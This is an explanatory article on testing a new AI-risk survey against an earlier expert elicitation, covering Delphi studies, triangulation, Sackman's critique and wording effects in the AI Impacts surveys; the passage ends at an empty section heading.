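# Testing a new risk survey against an earlier expert elicitation

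## What it means to test a survey against an earlier elicitation

When there is little data on a risk, researchers often ask experts, forecasters or the public about it and report the answers as probabilities, ratings or rankings. Other people might have answered differently, so researchers often compare their results with those of an earlier study that asked different respondents about the same risk. When the two sets of results agree, researchers tend to call their conclusions robust.

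In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, with each expert rating the risks within their own field (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, was at least 10%. Suppose another team asks 200 insurance underwriters the same questions a year later. The underwriters also rank cyberattacks near the top, but their average probability for most of the risks is 4%. Whether the earlier finding holds depends on which finding the team is testing, what else changed besides the respondents, and how large a difference the team counts as agreement.

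### Elicitations, Delphi studies, surveys and tournaments

An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from people chosen for their knowledge. It usually yields a range or a distribution for each unknown quantity. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a medical elicitation in which three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology gave a median, quartiles, a minimum and a maximum for each of five quantities in a planned trial. They also answered ten seed questions, whose answers the analysts can check to see how well each expert judges.

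Many elicitations add discussion among the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the material alone and writes a first estimate with reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements, each expert gives a revised estimate, and the analysts combine these.

A Delphi study is an elicitation in several anonymous rounds, in which respondents see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* that anonymity keeps personal sensitivities out of the exchange. The rounds may bring opinions together or drive them apart. The study produces a final group judgement, the reasons for it and some measure of consensus. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and, for their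 ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk, counted consensus where 90% of the ratings lay within one point of the median. By the last round, members of the panel (the people who answer one elicitation or survey) have read one another's views, so their final answers are no longer independent.

In an ordinary opinion survey, each respondent answers once, alone, and without seeing the other answers. The result is the spread of opinion in a sample, and it applies to a wider population only if the sample represents that population.

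A forecasting tournament rewards people for accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one that ran for four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments who usually do not specialise in the subject. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Organisers can score a tournament's forecasts once the outcomes are known, which will take decades for questions about the year 2100.

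### What changes between the two studies

A team can measure how stable answers are by asking the same people again. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports on the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. On a four-level scale, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. A financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some of those people may have changed their minds for good reason. Individual changes can also cancel out and leave the group's average where it was. Even so, a team should not expect the answers of two different groups to match more closely than the same people's answers on two occasions.

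Sometimes researchers want to measure the change over time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collect monthly forecasts from a panel of 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the first updates to a question the panel answered in the summer of 2025.

Replicating a survey means putting the same questions to a new sample of the same kind. Panels recruited by the same rules that answer the same questions separately are called parallel panels, and a difference between them shows how much the results depend on who happened to accept the invitation. A confidence interval is a statistical substitute for recruiting another panel. For the risk they call dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems with skills such as deception or weapons design, Saeri and colleagues report an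 average probability of catastrophe of 21.5%. They resampled their own respondents to get a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval indicates roughly how another panel of similar AI experts might answer, but not how underwriters would.

Asking a different kind of respondent is triangulation of sources. The 2022 tournament is an unusually clean example, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same months under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Wording cannot explain that gap, and expertise may not explain all of it. According to a passage from the full report, quoted by a reader beneath the announcement, about 42% of the experts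 had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement.

Finally, a team can keep the same kind of respondent and change the method. Another reader of the same announcement pointed to a result in the institute's survey of the public. When respondents had to give odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to it.

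Published comparisons often change several of these things together. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They adapted a question from a 2023 opinion survey of AI researchers, about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' median was 5%. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median beforehand was about 50%. Kestin and Soares give five likely reasons for the gap:

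- the attendees had chosen to come to a talk with that title;
- the two populations differ in other ways;
- the new question told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded;
- it offered seven bands where the researchers had typed in a number;
- more than two years had passed.

Their data cannot separate these explanations. A linking question, one repeated word for word in both surveys, at least rules out differences in wording. Kestin and Soares also included one, a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement still ranged from about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey to 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and 93% of the 89 respondents before the talk.

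### Where a new group of respondents fits in Denzin's typology

Triangulation means addressing one question with sources or methods that have different weaknesses, and comparing the answers. Foresight researchers, who study possible futures as a help to planning, use the term as social scientists do, and most of its vocabulary comes from the sociologist Norman Denzin. Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, distinguishes four basic types:

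- Data triangulation draws on different times, places or persons.
- Investigator triangulation uses several observers instead of one.
- Theory triangulation interprets the same material through more than one theoretical scheme.
- Methodological triangulation uses more than one method, or several variants of a single method.

Surveying a new group of respondents is a form of data triangulation because it varies the persons. Grand Canyon University's *Epistemic Issues, Part 2*, a teaching guide to the typology, lists groups among the data sources a researcher can compare. A later survey also varies the time and, if a new team runs it, the investigators. It does not add a second method, so when both studies ask people to type probabilities into a form, any weakness of that procedure affects both, however different the people are.

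*Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) reconstructs a case in which the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois did the reverse, holding the households fixed and varying the method. In Philadelphia in the 1890s, he wanted to know what Black households earned, but he trusted none of his ways of finding out. He made four estimates for each household: from what the family said, from the usual pay in its members' occupations, from the working time they reported losing, and from the look of the home and its occupants. He settled on an income bracket using three or more of the four. By comparing methods, he could catch a family that misreported its income. A second survey of other families would have been open to the same misreporting.

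Social scientists disagree about what triangulation is for. Denzin treats its critical or interpretive version as an alternative to validation that adds depth, and he expects different sources to give different pictures. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, use a narrower sense, in which researchers use independent sources to check whether a result is an artefact of how they obtained it. Anyone who calls a survey finding robust because an earlier panel agreed is relying on the narrower sense.

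### Four kinds of conclusion

A risk survey can support a statement about a level ("the median is 5%"), an order ("cyberattacks rank above job loss"), a direction ("precautions would lower the risk") or a threshold ("the probability exceeds 10%"). Comparing it with an earlier elicitation can confirm some of these statements better than others. The table lists the five risks that experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated as most severe, with the average probability of catastrophe for each, alongside results from two invented later panels.

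| Risk | Saeri and colleagues | Invented panel A | Invented panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 10.8% | 20% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 10.5% | 22% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 9.0% | 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 8.3% | 18% |
| False information | 12.8% | 6.4% | 12% |

Panel A halves every figure, which preserves the ranking but leaves only two of the five risks above 10%. Panel B's figures stay within two percentage points of the earlier ones and inside every confidence interval that Saeri and colleagues report. All five risks remain above 10%, but two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places. Panel B's results would therefore change funding priorities based on the ranking, and panel A's would change an insurance premium based on the levels.

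Neither column provides a test of direction, which requires answers under two conditions. Saeri and colleagues asked for both. When their experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, average severity ratings fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. A later panel could give much lower ratings overall and still confirm that ratings fall under those precautions.

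Conclusions about whether a risk exceeds a threshold can easily change when the estimates are close to it. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% threshold as a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to their severity scale could move individual risks above or below it. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of a global catastrophe at 20% and superforecasters put it at 9%, so both estimates exceed 5% but only the experts' exceeds 10%. Rankings can differ even within one study. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity among Saeri and colleagues' risks, but 8th when all the experts picked the three areas that worried them most.

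### The five steps of the check

1. **Design.** The team decides what to carry over from the earlier study and what to change. The fewer things it changes, the fewer explanations a difference can have.
2. **Match.** It puts both sets of answers on the same definitions, period and type of average. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, where the 2022 tournament required 800 million, and the tournament's probabilities for 2030 were accordingly far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%.
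3. **Measure.** It compares the gap with an equivalence margin, the largest difference, fixed in advance, that would still count as agreement. The choice matters a great deal. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a margin under which 2% and 20% agree.
4. **Interpret.** It asks what produced the agreement or the gap. A gap may come from a different mix of respondents, from wording or from a real change of opinion. Agreement may come from a shared error, a mistake that affects both surveys because their respondents rely on the same information, assumptions or question wording.
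5. **Compare with outcomes, where there are any.** Only this step tests the answers against events.

### Robustness and accuracy

A conclusion is robust if it stays the same when a stated feature of the study, here the respondents, changes, and accurate if it matches the world. Kuorikoski and Marchionni hold that triangulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing truth. It is useful because it controls for the errors of particular sources, and it becomes less useful as the sources come to share those errors. Likewise, if 5% was a sound estimate in 2023, a lecture audience's answer of 50% does not make it unsound.

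A single event also cannot settle which probability was right, because extinction and survival are both possible whether the probability is 5% or 50%. Researchers can only score forecasters over many questions with nearer dates. The 2022 tournament included such questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above the forecasts on three test sets. It also reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, so a change of respondents did not change the direction of the error. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 6% for human extinction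 or the superforecasters' 1%.

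## Triangulation and repeated panels in foresight research

Some staff at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, studied how to combine the opinions of horse-racing tipsters before RAND developed the Delphi method. Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method* that tipsters were attractive to study because they publish forecasts every day and anyone can check them within 24 hours. By contrast, in the first published Delphi study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked 82 people about scientific and technological breakthroughs up to the year 2000 and beyond. Nobody could check most of the answers for decades, but planners had to decide at the time whether to rely on them.

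A researcher can examine how a panel reached its answers, or compare those answers with a second source on the same question, such as another panel, another method or a different kind of evidence. Foresight researchers call any such comparison triangulation, and they do not always want the sources to agree.

### Confirming, completing and provoking conflict

Suppose a city asks a panel of engineers when driverless buses will carry a tenth of its passengers, and the median answer is 2035. The city might consult a second group to confirm the result, putting the same question to other engineers or to vehicle insurers and hoping for a date close to 2035. It might instead want a fuller picture. Bus drivers and passengers could describe who would lose work and who would refuse to board, which would neither support nor contradict the 2035 estimate. Or the city might want to expose the engineers'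 assumptions. If the insurers answer 2050 because nobody has settled who pays after a crash, the city learns that the engineers had assumed this would be settled quickly.

The city hopes for agreement when it seeks confirmation. Agreement matters little when the city wants a fuller picture, and is disappointing when the city is looking for hidden assumptions. A team that picks its purpose after seeing the answers can therefore call any result a success.

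In much foresight writing, the purpose of combining methods is to get a fuller picture. Many practitioners say they build plausible images of the future to help people decide what to do now, rather than trying to predict it. To do this, they combine qualitative and quantitative methods. Scenario writing and similar qualitative methods can deal with motives, values and sudden shocks for which no figures exist. Quantitative methods add precision and make assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them.

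One hybrid system, E-lab, seats a small group of experts at networked laptops. It builds on the nominal group technique, a structured meeting in which usually nine to twelve experts write down ideas alone, examine them together and then formally rate them. In E-lab, the experts type their ideas anonymously and at the same time, sort and extend them, assess the possible consequences and work towards agreement. The written ideas and the scores complement each other, but neither can confirm the other because the same few people produced both and scored only the possibilities they had thought of.

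Researchers also pair Delphi with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change in databases, websites, news reports and conversations. They use the scan to collect evidence of what is already happening and the Delphi study to collect judgements about what will follow, often 25 to 50 years ahead. Researchers can scan first and use the findings to write the Delphi questionnaire, or run the two at the same time.

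Scanning first probably produces a better questionnaire, but it also makes the panel's answers depend partly on the scan. If a scan turns up three promising battery designs and the questionnaire then asks about those three, the panel's interest in batteries is partly a result of the scan. Running the two separately makes agreement between them more informative, though the panel members may still have read news reports that the scan also covered.

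Other researchers have looked for disagreement among experts. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critical review based on about 150 Delphi studies, describes two early examples. In one, Derian and Morize studied medical forecasts using factor analysis, which identifies answers that vary together, and found that their experts fell into subgroups with consistent opinions. They argued that someone planning an artificial heart project should know how the opinions of researchers, clinicians and surgeons differ, which a single average hides.

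In a 1972 study for Bell Canada, Bedford asked 25 housewives and 26 experts about future communication services in the home. The two groups' forecasts showed no consistent statistical differences, and Bedford found the written answers more useful than the numbers. Bedford then abandoned consensus as a goal and designed a procedure for "controlled conflict" between contrasting groups. Comparing medians will not reveal that two groups can give the same date for different reasons.

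### Sackman's critique of Delphi

Sackman worked at RAND, where Delphi began, and wrote his review for the US Air Force. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice. He advised institutions to stop using it until researchers had shown by experiment that its methods were sound.

He judged Delphi by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests, one of which concerns stability over time. He argued that for Delphi this standard means repeating the questionnaire later with an independent sample of panel members, following the original procedure, and comparing the results. He wrote that the Delphi literature reported no such replication.

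The gap mattered to him because an unstable measure makes a poor forecast. He argued that a test cannot correlate with outcomes more strongly than it correlates with itself. Classical test theory sets a higher limit, the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 allows a correlation with outcomes of up to about 0.71. Norman Dalkey, one of Delphi's developers, had split some of his results into halves and found that the halves usually correlated between 0.4 and 0.6.

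Sackman considered those figures less informative because Dalkey had calculated them after the panel members saw one another's answers. He doubted that agreement after feedback reflected better judgement, and he compared it with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif reported in 1936. Sherif's subjects sat in a dark room and watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because there is nothing to compare it with. They first estimated the movement alone, and their estimates differed widely. After three more sessions in groups of two or three, in which they heard one another's estimates, each group had converged on a common figure without learning anything more about the light.

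Experts on a Delphi panel often give very different first-round estimates. Baran's 1971 study of two-way information services for the home asked about cashless payments, and first-round estimates of the average transaction value ran from one cent to $100. If later rounds narrow such a range, the panelists may have exchanged good arguments or may simply have followed the median. A team comparing two Delphi studies should therefore look at the first-round answers as well as the final ones, since two panels can each reach near-agreement on a different figure.

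Sackman also suspected that panel members gave the questions little thought. When he answered a Bell Canada questionnaire himself, he needed 65 minutes for 207 questions, or about 19 seconds each. He thought many Delphi questions described future events so loosely that respondents read their own scenarios into them, as people do with inkblots. If so, a second panel can reproduce the first panel's median while its members have different events in mind.

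His example of a badly chosen panel came from a series of articles in the *New Yorker*. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was working for a US government department, using Delphi to reach a consensus on safe exposure to asbestos. According to the articles, Dr Selikoff was the only member of the health panel who had neither worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry nor accepted its support for research on asbestos disease. A second panel recruited in the same way might well have agreed with the first. Selikoff suggested a better check by asking why anyone should guess at the effects of asbestos when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

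Sackman then questioned whether the experts' knowledge made any difference. He reasoned that if informed laypeople give the same answers, the emphasis on experts is misplaced. Besides Bedford's study, he drew on work by Cantril, McGregor, Kaplan and colleagues, Campbell, and Reisman and colleagues, and on exercises with his own students.

| Source of the comparison | Groups | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
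| Cantril and McGregor, 1938 (two studies) | Students and teachers, laypeople and professionals; over 600 people in all | Complex social events | No statistically significant differences |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 1950 | Better-informed and less-informed halves of a group of 26 | Social and technological events | 56% and 50% correct on short-term predictions |
| Campbell, 1966 | More and less experienced economic forecasters | 16 economic indicators | More experienced group closer in 20 comparisons, less experienced in 10, two ties |
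| Reisman and colleagues, 1969 | Laypeople and experts | Ratings of 250 social service packages | Ratings highly correlated |
| Sackman's classes | About a dozen graduate students at a time, and the 1964 Delphi panel | Order in which events in automation and science would occur | Median rank correlation of about 0.70 |

Kaplan and Campbell compared the groups' accuracy, while Reisman and Sackman compared how closely the groups' answers matched. Sackman counted all these comparisons towards one conclusion, but two groups can be equally accurate and still disagree on most questions, or give the same answers and both be wrong. Several of the samples were also small, so there may be a real difference even where none was statistically significant.

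Sackman conceded that his classroom exercises were informal. The students answered about six years after the experts, and he had not randomised the order of the events, so the list may have given clues. A rank correlation also compares only the order of events, so it can be perfect even when two groups date the events decades apart.

Sackman asked for independent replications, in which agreement would have counted in Delphi's favour, but when his students agreed with the experts he counted it against Delphi. Both readings can be right because the two comparisons test different things. Agreement between two expert panels suggests that the result does not depend on which experts accepted the invitation, while agreement between experts and students suggests that it does not depend on expertise either. In that case the result is more robust than anyone had claimed, but the experts' knowledge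 is no longer a special reason to believe it.

### The replies of Delphi's defenders

Olaf Helmer, who had helped develop Delphi and write the 1964 study, called Sackman's review a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a whole issue of responses in 1975.

The defence of Delphi most relevant to repeating a panel is that the method was never meant to produce repeatable results. Gordon writes that Delphi panels are usually small and do not aim at statistical significance. He says one panel's results do not predict the response of a larger population "or even a different Delphi panel". He values panels for the ideas they produce and the arguments for extreme positions. Since he wants knowledgeable people and not a representative sample, Sackman's complaints about sampling largely do not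 apply.

This defence limits what can be concluded from Delphi results. The 1964 study reported a median date for each event, and a planner who uses such a date is treating it as more than the opinion of 82 people on one occasion. A team that accepts Gordon's view also cannot call an earlier Delphi result unreliable merely because a new panel disagrees with it.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Dayé (2018) traces how Delphi's creators first saw it as a technique, a few years later as a scientific method, and later still as a tool. Sackman held Delphi to the standards of a scientific method, while Gordon's defence suits a tool for drawing out ideas and arguments.

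Delphi's supporters could also point to experiments, some of which had tested it on almanac questions, such as the population of a city, whose answers researchers can look up. Sackman replied that success with fixed facts is weak evidence of success with complex future events. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, had already tried to address this problem by asking eight groups of about 20 students and graduates short-range prediction questions in a two-round Delphi. They found the procedure at least as effective as it had been with almanac questions.

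That answers part of the objection, but students making short-range predictions are still very different from scientists forecasting the year 2000. *Delphi* (1991), a later review of the research and theory, also cautions that the typical laboratory exercise differs in important ways from the original technique.

Sackman admitted that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. His review shows that few researchers had measured reliability properly, but not how reliable the forecasts were.

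### Studies that repeated a panel

When Sackman wrote that nobody had replicated a Delphi study, he meant that nobody had repeated one with a later, independent panel and the original procedure. He did discuss looser comparisons, including one by McLoughlin in 1969 in which two groups of experts separately forecast the dates of the same 55 events. For events that the experts expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino, a defender of Delphi, called this a "high degree of consistency". Sackman doubled the figure and concluded that the true median might lie up to seven years either side of the forecast. He thought this 14-year band was far too wide for events expected within 20 years.

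Sackman's calculation is slightly off. Suppose each group's median differs from the average median of many such groups by a random error with standard deviation *s*. If the two groups' errors are independent, the difference between their medians has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Setting that equal to 3.54 gives an *s* of about 2.5 years. If the errors are also roughly normal, one group's median lies within about five years of that average 95% of the time, so the band is about ten years wide. Sackman's seven years is how far a second group's median is likely to fall from the first group's.

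Neither figure reflects errors that both groups share. If everyone in 1969 underestimated how long large projects take, both medians could be 15 years too early and still fall in the same year. The standard deviation also doesn't measure a constant gap between the groups. It would be zero if one group had placed every event exactly ten years later than the other.

In 1970, Sahr compared three Delphi studies from the Institute for the Future (IFTF) in about 50 pages of descriptive figures. Sackman complained that the report contained no measure of reliability. Also in 1970, Ament compared the Delphi forecasts of 1964 with those of 1969. Ament made forecasts too, and the IFTF catalogue lists a September 1969 report in which Gordon and Ament forecast scientific and technological developments and their consequences for society.

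Gordon describes Ament's comparison as a review with the advantage of hindsight, but five years gave little hindsight about the year 2000. A comparison over that interval is mostly between two sets of opinions. It also requires choosing whether to compare dates or waiting times. If the median date for an event were 1980 in the first study and 1985 in the second, the panels would disagree about the date, but both would expect the event 16 years after their own study.

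Ono and Wedemeyer published their replication in 1994, 18 years after the original study. After so long, a second panel can see how the shorter-term forecasts turned out, so its answers are bound to mix new judgement with hindsight. For forecasts whose dates have passed, the historical record is a better comparison than a second panel's answers.

*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions in light of events since. The forecasts now looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Because the researchers returned to the same people, a change of respondents cannot explain these results, except to the extent that some of the original contributors did not take part again.

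In *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, Förster and von der Gracht (2014) compared the quantitative and qualitative answers of a panel of company staff with those of a panel of outsiders. They found several significant differences between the panels' evaluations and concluded that a company should consult the two groups differently for different strategic purposes. Employees may know about company plans that outsiders don't, and their careers may depend on those plans. A difference between the panels does not by itself show which of these factors influenced the answers.

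Job titles and employers may also be the wrong characteristics to compare. In *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, Spickermann, von der Gracht and Zimmermann (2014) looked at both surface-level diversity (readily visible traits such as age) and deep-level diversity (traits such as values). They ran a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that explores opposing views, on the future of travel that combines several means of transport. They wanted to know which panel members had an extreme response style, that is, tended to choose the ends of a scale.

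Values significantly influenced this tendency. Expertise mattered especially in combination with other characteristics, and age changed how environmental values related to response style. Two panels matched on expertise could therefore still use the scale differently.

Suppose everyone on two ten-person panels thinks a development likely and rates it on a five-point scale. In the first panel, eight people choose 4 and two choose 5, for an average of 4.2. In the second, three choose 4 and seven choose 5, for an average of 4.7. The second panel's members may only be readier to use the end of the scale, but a reader would conclude that they were more confident.

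### Choosing a second group and judging agreement

Gordon's advice on recruiting a Delphi panel also helps in choosing a second one. He separates forecasts of what will happen, judgements of whether it should happen, and questions about how to achieve or prevent it. Forecasts may call for researchers at the frontier of their field. Judgements of desirability have a moral or political side that technical knowledge does not cover, and policy questions need people who know what is feasible. A second group can therefore be a good check on one kind of question and a poor check on another. A city's bus drivers, for instance, may know little about sensors but a great deal about which routes would work.

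Researchers often find panel members by asking experts to recommend other experts, which Gordon calls daisy chaining. He warns that this can select cliques. If the first panel also nominates the second, both may come from the same circle of friends and share its opinions. Gordon suggests making a table of the skills the questions require and checking which candidates have them. A team could fill the same table twice, using separate sources of candidates, to form two panels with similar expertise but different people.

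Sackman wanted researchers to publish the age, sex, training and other relevant characteristics of their panels as group totals, so that members could remain anonymous. Without these figures from the first study, a later team cannot tell how much its own panel differs. He also wanted researchers to account for dropouts. In Bedford's study, those who left were considerably more critical of the exercise than those who stayed. Two panels can therefore agree partly because the sceptics have left both. The work of Spickermann and colleagues gives a reason to ask panel members about their values as well.

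None of this advice includes a rule for deciding when two panels agree. Martino and Sackman reached opposite verdicts on the same 3.54 years, and neither appears to have said beforehand how many years would be acceptable. Sackman treated forecasts with a rank correlation of about 0.70 as essentially the same, while Förster and von der Gracht reported which differences were statistically significant. A significance test shows whether chance could easily explain a difference, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

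Gordon comes closest to a rule when he discusses disagreement within a panel. If the panel's estimates will be used in a quantitative model, he suggests running the model with the extreme values to see whether the difference matters. Researchers could do the same with the medians of two panels. If the city would order the same buses whether the date is 2035 or 2040, the two answers agree well enough for that purchase, though perhaps not for deciding when to stop training drivers.

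## Designing the second survey so that a difference can be explained

As in Kestin and Soares's Harvard poll, a team that runs a second survey usually changes several things besides the respondents. The difference between the two results is then a sum of several effects:

*D* = *R* + *W* + *M* + *F* + *T* + *I* + *N*

Here *D* is the second result minus the first, and the other letters stand for the sources of difference:

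- *R*, respondents: the new people hold different opinions. Part of this may be a composition effect, which comes from a different mix of respondent types.
- *W*, wording: a framing effect from the definitions, the answer format or the questions that come earlier in the form.
- *M*, mode: people may answer an interviewer differently from a web page.
- *F*, feedback: Delphi respondents can revise their answers after feedback, and respondents to an ordinary survey cannot.
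- *T*, elapsed time: opinion has moved since the first survey.
- *I*, interactions: one change alters the size of another, as when a new wording sways laypeople more than specialists.
- *N*, sampling noise: other people of the same type would have given slightly different answers.

A single comparison gives the team only a value for *D*. Suppose AI experts put a risk at 12% on average, and two years later underwriters answer a revised question with an average of 5%. The underwriters may be less worried than the experts by seven percentage points, or the revision may have lowered everyone's answers by ten points while the underwriters are more worried by three. Both explanations fit the data, and a larger sample would not distinguish them, because it shrinks only *N*. A difference of zero is just as ambiguous, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel.

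The remedy is to build extra comparisons into the second survey, each with fewer changes. If the team gives half the underwriters the old question, it can fill in three of these four cells:

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% (first survey) | nobody asked |
| Underwriters | 9% | 5% |

The drop from 12% to 9% now reflects the change of respondents and the two-year gap, and the drop from 9% to 5% reflects the change of wording. The empty cell, the experts' answer to the new question, matters if the wording affects the two groups differently. If the experts had answered 11%, the new wording would have lowered their estimate by one point and the underwriters' by four, and the three-point difference would be an interaction between wording and group.

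### Linking questions and split wording

A linking question removes most of *W* if the team copies it from the earlier questionnaire, since a published summary may describe a different question. A reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its monthly AI panel, gives an example. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute later corrected it. A second team working from the first version would have asked for a probability and compared it with a forecast of other people's opinions.

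A linking question carries its faults into the new survey. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, accepts this drawback. In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the project kept every task from the 2016 questionnaire and still asked when each would become feasible, even if it thought AI could already do the task.

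A team that wants to improve a question's wording can randomly assign respondents in the new survey to the old or new version. Random assignment gives the two halves the same expected mix of people, on the same dates and in the same mode, so any difference between their answers comes from wording or noise. Assigning the new wording to late repliers, for example, would reintroduce *R*. Splitting the sample reduces precision. If individual answers have a standard deviation of σ and *N* people respond, the standard error is σ/√*N* for the average of the whole sample and 2σ/√*N* for the difference between the averages of the two halves. The comparison with the earlier survey also has to use only the half that received the old wording.

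Grace and colleagues tested a change to a question on whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. Earlier respondents had read four examples of such research. In 2023, half the respondents read the same four, and the other half also read a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The fifth example did not affect the results, so the researchers could combine the halves and compare them with earlier years.

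They also asked every question about dates in two formats. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 from the time of the survey, and gave a probability for each. For the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format. Combining both formats gave 24 years, or 2047. If another team had repeated only the fixed-years format a week later, with respondents who held the same views, it would have reported 2057 and might have concluded that its panel was a decade more sceptical. With only the fixed-probabilities format, it would have reported 2040.

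This effect has appeared in every survey in the series, so a team can expect it and include both formats. It is harder to predict which other changes matter. In 2023, three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment produced medians of 5%, 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods, calls the finding of "at least 5%" robust across the variants, which is correct because all three medians were at least 5%. But if two surveys used different variants, comparing their medians could still make the risk appear to have doubled.

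### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

The largest wording effect in the AI Impacts surveys comes from two similar-looking questions. In 2023, 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For a question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which had 774 respondents, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. Both questions included instructions to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

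On a literal reading, the dates should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself a complicated task, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every job. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain the 69-year gap. Elapsed time and survey mode cannot explain it either, because everyone filled in the same online survey in the same three weeks. Noise is also unlikely to explain it, because the gap exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, based on answers from December 2024.

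Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave different dates for tasks and occupations. The questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation", and the preprint of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) discusses several possible causes. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a disruption might give later dates for occupations. Before the occupation question, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have given dates for adoption despite the instruction not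 to.

An experiment could test some of these by randomly varying three features, with two settings each: the word used, the clause about science and the preceding questions about particular jobs. With 774 respondents, each of the eight resulting versions would go to about 97 people, but the main effect of each feature could still be estimated fairly precisely by comparing two groups of 387. Without such an experiment, the 69-year difference can be attributed only to all the differences together.

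Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast for tasks moved by 13 years. Switching the question from tasks to occupations moved it about five times as far, without any change in respondents or date. If a team asked underwriters about occupations and compared their answer with the researchers' forecast of 2047 for tasks, it could find a gap of several decades even if the two groups agreed completely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects of this kind among the well-documented biases of expert surveys. Unless the second survey includes a linking question, readers cannot subtract the framing effect from the gap.

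### Recontacting earlier respondents

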